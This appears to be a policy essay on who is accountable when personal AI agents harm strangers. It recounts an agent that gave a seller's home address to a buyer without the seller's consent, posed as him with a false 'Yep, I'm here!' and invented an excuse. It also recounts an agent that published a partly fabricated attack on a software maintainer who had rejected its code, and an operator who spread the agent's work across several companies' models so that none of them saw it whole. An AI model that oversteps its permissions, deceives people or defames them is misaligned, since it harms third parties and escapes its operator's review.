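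The solicitor's job depends on whether they have any control over the system. Young helped to design Garfield and can change it. A solicitor at a small firm that buys a similar product may be able to change only a few settings. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. If the SRA punished only that solicitor, the company that built the system would have little reason to improve it. The solicitor can still test the product before buying it and stop using it when clients or debtors complain, and it is fairer to judge them on those decisions than on a sentence the system wrote and they never saw.

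## When the agent speaks for a private person: Meta's Muse and the matplotlib incident

A solicitor who lets software send misleading letters can lose the right to practise, but a person who runs an AI agent at home needs no licence and usually has no regulator or compliance staff. In 2026 large companies began offering personal agents to the general public. Meta launched Muse in September, and OpenAI followed with a line called dots. In two incidents that year, an agent misled or attacked a stranger on behalf of a private person who says they had not read its messages.

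### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026 and let Muse deal with the buyers. He told Sataua (2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*) that he went into it "like a guinea pig".

According to the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb entered his address as the pickup location and told Muse to keep its conversations "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". He thought this let Muse answer messages without asking him each time, but he expected it to check with him before accepting an offer.

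A buyer named Usman offered $10 for the keyboard, which Robb had listed at CA$15. Muse accepted and sent him the address. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was there. At 9:27 Robb's account replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know about Usman. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse later apologized in Robb's name and made up the excuse that he had "got tied up".

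Usman told the Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). He learned otherwise a day later, when Robb sent his first message himself.

When Robb asked Muse why it had shared his address, it replied that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission, and that it had never asked for his consent. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the settings Robb describes. He says he then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but that Muse shared it again when he tested it with friends. Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

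The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The conversation with Usman is therefore better documented than the permissions, for which Robb is the main source.

### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software that people download about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a person who understands it takes part. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the software faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. He had reserved the task for beginners learning how to contribute.

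The agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a post about him on its own blog, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent accused him of prejudice against AI, claimed that he felt threatened and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom", and invented some of the details. It later published an apology but left the post online.

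The agent's post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's post instead of his account. This is an informal count by the person under attack, but it is plausible, since few readers would check the original request. The news site Ars Technica added to the confusion by publishing an article that attributed AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh, then withdrew it.

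The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator ran the agent with OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and gave it separate accounts. They also switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent did.

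By this account, the operator rarely sent more than a few words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the post or reading it in advance. After hearing about the reaction, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, then left it running for six days without explaining why.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be obnoxious or leak private information. Nothing in the file called for attacks on anyone.

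Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it. He points out that the research and writing, done during 59 hours of continuous activity, were too fast for a person. But nobody can verify the operator's statement, and the personality file could be fake. Some caution is sensible, because people posing as AI produced a lot of the activity on a social network for AI agents that was popular that month, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

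Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The operator's name is still not public.

### Why the codes stop short

The content standard is easy to apply to the keyboard sale because the message "Yep, I'm here!" was false and kept a buyer waiting outside a building. If a shop's agent had sent it, the CMA would treat it as the shop's own message.

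Robb is not a shop, though, and UK consumer law binds only traders. Ontario's consumer protection law likewise covers only sellers who are in business. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA's expectations about testing and reviewing agents also apply to traders. The UK's CAP Code expressly excludes private classified advertisements. A regulator could argue that Robb was acting for his business, since he reviews technology for a living and posted about the experiment, but that argument would not work for most people who sell a keyboard.

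The attack on Shambaugh is further from what the codes cover. The agent was offering free code and had no customers, so its post was not advertising, a sales practice or an investment communication. No professional body could step in either. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* suggests that if agents began writing exams or articles for actuaries, the profession would probably identify the people behind them and discipline them. A volunteer software project can do little more than block the agent's account.

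There are good reasons to leave private people out of these codes. It would be unreasonable to require documentary evidence from someone who calls their sofa comfortable, and one dishonest private seller can mislead only a few buyers. But when many private sellers use the same agent, they may share its faults. Muse had 3 million downloads within days of its launch. If 1% of those users let it sell something, and one sale in 100 goes as Robb's did, 300 buyers will turn up at addresses that nobody meant to give them. Each seller will have done little harm, and only the company that supplies the agent can see the pattern.

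### Whom the victims could sue

| Possible defendant | Keyboard sale | Attack on Shambaugh | Main legal routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Robb | Anonymous hobbyist | Contract, defamation |
| Supplier of the agent software | Meta | OpenClaw's developers | Consumer and privacy law if the supplier is a business |
| Developer of the model | Meta | Several AI companies | Negligence, if the developer had reason to expect the harm |
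| Platform or host | Meta (Facebook Marketplace) | GitHub | Often immune in the US; duties after a complaint in the UK |

General law does cover private operators. Under Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, a person can make a contract by dealing with someone else's software, so Usman could argue that Robb sold him the keyboard for $10. Robb had also let Muse write from his account, which is a good basis for apparent authority. But the contract claim is worth about $5 plus the cost of the trip. A claim based on the false message is worth even less, because Usman left 11 minutes after receiving it.

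Shambaugh's possible claim is more serious. In US law, defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and a private person suing over a matter of public concern must show at least negligence. A court would probably read much of the post, including "insecurity" and "fiefdom", as opinion, but the invented details could count as statements of fact. The operator had given the agent a blog and repeatedly told it to respond without asking, so the lack of review supports a finding of negligence. California's AB 316 would also prevent the operator from using the agent's autonomy as a defense.

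The six days also matter because the operator knew about the post once the agent reported the reaction, and had full control of the blog. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a bar owner could be liable for defamatory words a customer had written on the toilet wall, if the owner knew about them and left them there.

English law would treat the opinions differently. The defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and an operator who never read the post can hardly have held the opinions in it. Shambaugh would still have to show serious harm to his reputation.

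All these claims need a named defendant. A claimant in the US can sue an unknown person and ask a court to make GitHub disclose its records, but many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, to protect anonymous speakers. GitHub's terms allow accounts for software only if a human sets them up, provides an email address and accepts responsibility for what the account does. But that address may not lead to a person, especially if the operator tried to hide.

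The companies that supply the technology are easier to find but harder to blame. A model developer that saw only part of the agent's activity probably had no reason to expect the post, and having such a reason is the test the FTC settled on in the Rytr case. New EU rules on defective products will cover software from 9 December 2026, but they provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for lost time or a damaged reputation. They also exclude free software supplied outside a business.

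GitHub, which hosted the agent's blog, has the strongest defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It also protects users who pass on other people's words. The operator could try to rely on this protection, but the agent is not a person and so cannot count as somebody else. Meta would have trouble using Section 230 in the keyboard case because its own software composed the messages, though courts have not settled how the law applies to text that a company's model writes.

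The UK ties a host's protection to whether the victim can find the author. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence if it did not post the statement itself. It can lose that defence if the victim cannot identify the author and the website does not follow a set procedure after the victim complains. The procedure requires the website to forward the complaint and remove the post unless the author replies within a few days. An author who wants the post to stay up must give the website a name and postal address. An agent could answer the complaint in time, but the website would remove the post unless the agent's operator supplied the name.

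The Online Safety Act 2023 also requires a platform deciding whether a bot's post is illegal to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. The rule applies to crimes such as harassment but not to defamation, which is only a civil wrong in the UK.

### What the UK regulators expect

The DRCF published a joint statement on 30 October 2026 that describes what its four members are doing about personal agents in their own fields. The CMA covers consumer protection, the FCA financial services, the Information Commission data protection, and the communications regulator Ofcom online safety. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) followed the statement with a letter to the Chancellor and other ministers, which also sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

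Both documents place responsibility mainly on the companies offering the agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter, in which the regulators complain that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators want companies to talk to them before launching an agent in the UK, not after something goes wrong.

This approach works well for an agent like Muse. Robb was Meta's customer, so consumer law covers their dealings, though not those between Robb and Usman. A regulator could test whether the permission prompt misled users. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users believe that "Allow Always" lets Muse answer questions about an item but not accept offers or give out an address. That share would probably be enough under the FTC's deception test, and whether Muse can give out a user's home address is plainly material.

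The CMA might be able to protect a buyer in Usman's position. The UK's 2024 Act defines commercial practices broadly enough to include a trader's conduct in supplying a consumer's product to another person. Meta could be that trader, since its software negotiated the sale. Meta would reply that it only supplied a tool and that Robb was the seller. No UK court has decided the point.

The Information Commission has taken a similar position on data protection. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that its director of technology regulation said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The Commission has asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents. Data protection law does not generally cover individuals handling information for purely personal or household purposes, so the code will probably affect Meta more than its users.

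The regulators' approach does not fit the agent that attacked Shambaugh. OpenClaw runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and Shambaugh points out that no central company can shut its agents down. A regulator could write to the companies whose models the operator used, but each saw only a fragment of the agent's activity. The operator is neither a trader nor a firm bringing a product to market, so the victim is left with the private claims, which depend on identifying the operator.

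The DRCF's March 2026 paper on agentic AI had already described how one agent can trigger duties under several regimes at once, exposing gaps between them. A personal agent that sells a bicycle, shares an address and moves money could involve three of the DRCF's four regulators. Loosemore's criticism is aimed at the government, which has not published a position on agents that use public services for citizens.

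### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Usman had Robb's name and address but did not know he was talking to software. A duty to disclose AI would deal with this directly, and the EU now has one. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. A company can omit this disclosure only if the fact would be obvious to someone very like the average consumer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

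The duty falls on the company that provides the system, so it does not matter whether the seller is a business. In the EU, Muse would have had to tell Usman what it was, regardless of Robb's instructions about sounding human. The Act's exemption for free software does not extend to Article 50, so the duty can also cover the suppliers of programs like OpenClaw. It is less clear whether the duty would apply to OpenClaw itself, because its suppliers could describe it as a tool for its owner that only sometimes contacts other people.

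Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility. But this part of the Act does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist whose agent writes a blog would probably be exempt.

Rules elsewhere have more gaps. According to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, the CMA wants businesses to be open about when consumers are interacting with an agent. This does not apply to private sellers. A California law in force since 2019 does apply to private individuals. It bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, but only if the person using the bot intends to deceive. Robb had never heard of the buyer, so he could not have intended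 to deceive them.

Before Article 50 applied, few agents seem to have disclosed by default that they were AI. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no documentation of this practice for 21 of them. At least six were built to look like an ordinary person's browser to the websites they visited. Some of the 21 may disclose themselves without documenting it. The index also predates Muse, and the EU rule should have improved disclosure since.

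Disclosure would have helped Usman, who might have asked to speak to the seller before driving across town with his family. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because the agent in his case openly described itself as an AI and complained of discrimination for being one, and a quarter of the comments he saw still took its side. Labels also did little to change shoppers' choices in the bookshop experiment.

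### Logs

Shambaugh's three explanations have different legal consequences. If the operator ordered the post, the claim against them is strong. If the agent wrote it alone, a court has to decide whether the operator was careless. A complete log would settle which explanation is correct, but the only independent record is the agent's activity on GitHub.

Muse runs on Meta's own cloud computers, so Meta should be able to reconstruct the keyboard sale. But the operator of an agent run at home holds the log and can edit it. To make later edits detectable, the software could compute a short code, called a hash, from the whole log every hour and send it to an outside service that records the time. Changing even one word in the log afterwards would produce a different code. A matching code would show that the log had not been altered since, but not that it was complete, because the operator could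 have given instructions outside the system. An operator can also remove this feature from free software.

The model companies also have partial records. A court could order each company to produce them, but it would need to know which customer accounts to ask about, which again requires knowing who the operator was.

Keeping logs also reduces privacy. A complete record of the keyboard sale would include Usman's messages and his photograph of the door, which he sent believing that only a private seller would see them. Personal agents hold far more, because they read their users' email and calendars. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, warned in Sataua's article that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. A duty to keep logs could cover only messages sent to outsiders and the instructions behind them, and last only a few months. That would have been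 enough in both cases.

### Identifiers that lead to a person

Researchers have proposed giving each agent an identifier that links it to whoever is responsible for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. Alan Chan and colleagues discussed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). One version would work like this:

1. The operator registers the agent with a registry, which checks the operator's identity and issues a number and a secret digital key.
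2. The agent uses the key to sign every message it sends.
3. The website that receives the message checks the signature. Readers see the number but not the operator's name.
4. A person whom the agent harms reports the number. The registry can warn the operator or suspend the agent, and gives up the name only if a court orders it.

Parts of this system already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can confirm that they come from OpenAI. The signature does not identify the customer who gave the instructions.

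The main limit of registration is that a person who wants to avoid responsibility will not register their agent. A website could refuse messages from unregistered agents, but an agent using an ordinary account looks like any other user. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 50,000 from unregistered agents and the rest from people, and has a detector that catches 80% of the agents' posts and wrongly flags 2% of the people's. It would block 40,000 posts by agents and miss 10,000. It would also block 19,000 posts by people, almost a third of all the posts it blocked.

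Identifiers would still help with careless operators, who are probably more common than malicious ones. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to see what an agent could do and might have registered it if OpenClaw had made registration the default. Shambaugh could then have reported the agent's identifier on the first day. A warning from the registry might have led the operator to read what the agent was publishing, and a suspension would have stopped the agent.

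The objections come mostly from defenders of anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out unsigned political leaflets. A person who asks an agent to post their views is also speaking, and a law that made them register first could be challenged under that precedent. The attack on Shambaugh was part of a real debate about whether volunteer projects should accept code from AI, and much of what the attack said was the kind of harsh opinion that US law protects.

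Registries are also dangerous to the people in them. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify their users' real names in 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from two popular services, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck the requirement down as a violation of free speech. A registry of agents would hold similar information, and Robb complained that Muse had given his address to a stranger.

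A narrower law could require identifiers only for agents that buy, sell or negotiate. It would raise few free speech problems, because governments have much more freedom to regulate commercial dealings than opinions. But it would have told the buyer little in the keyboard sale, since the buyer already knew the seller's name and where the seller lived, and it would not have covered the blog post.
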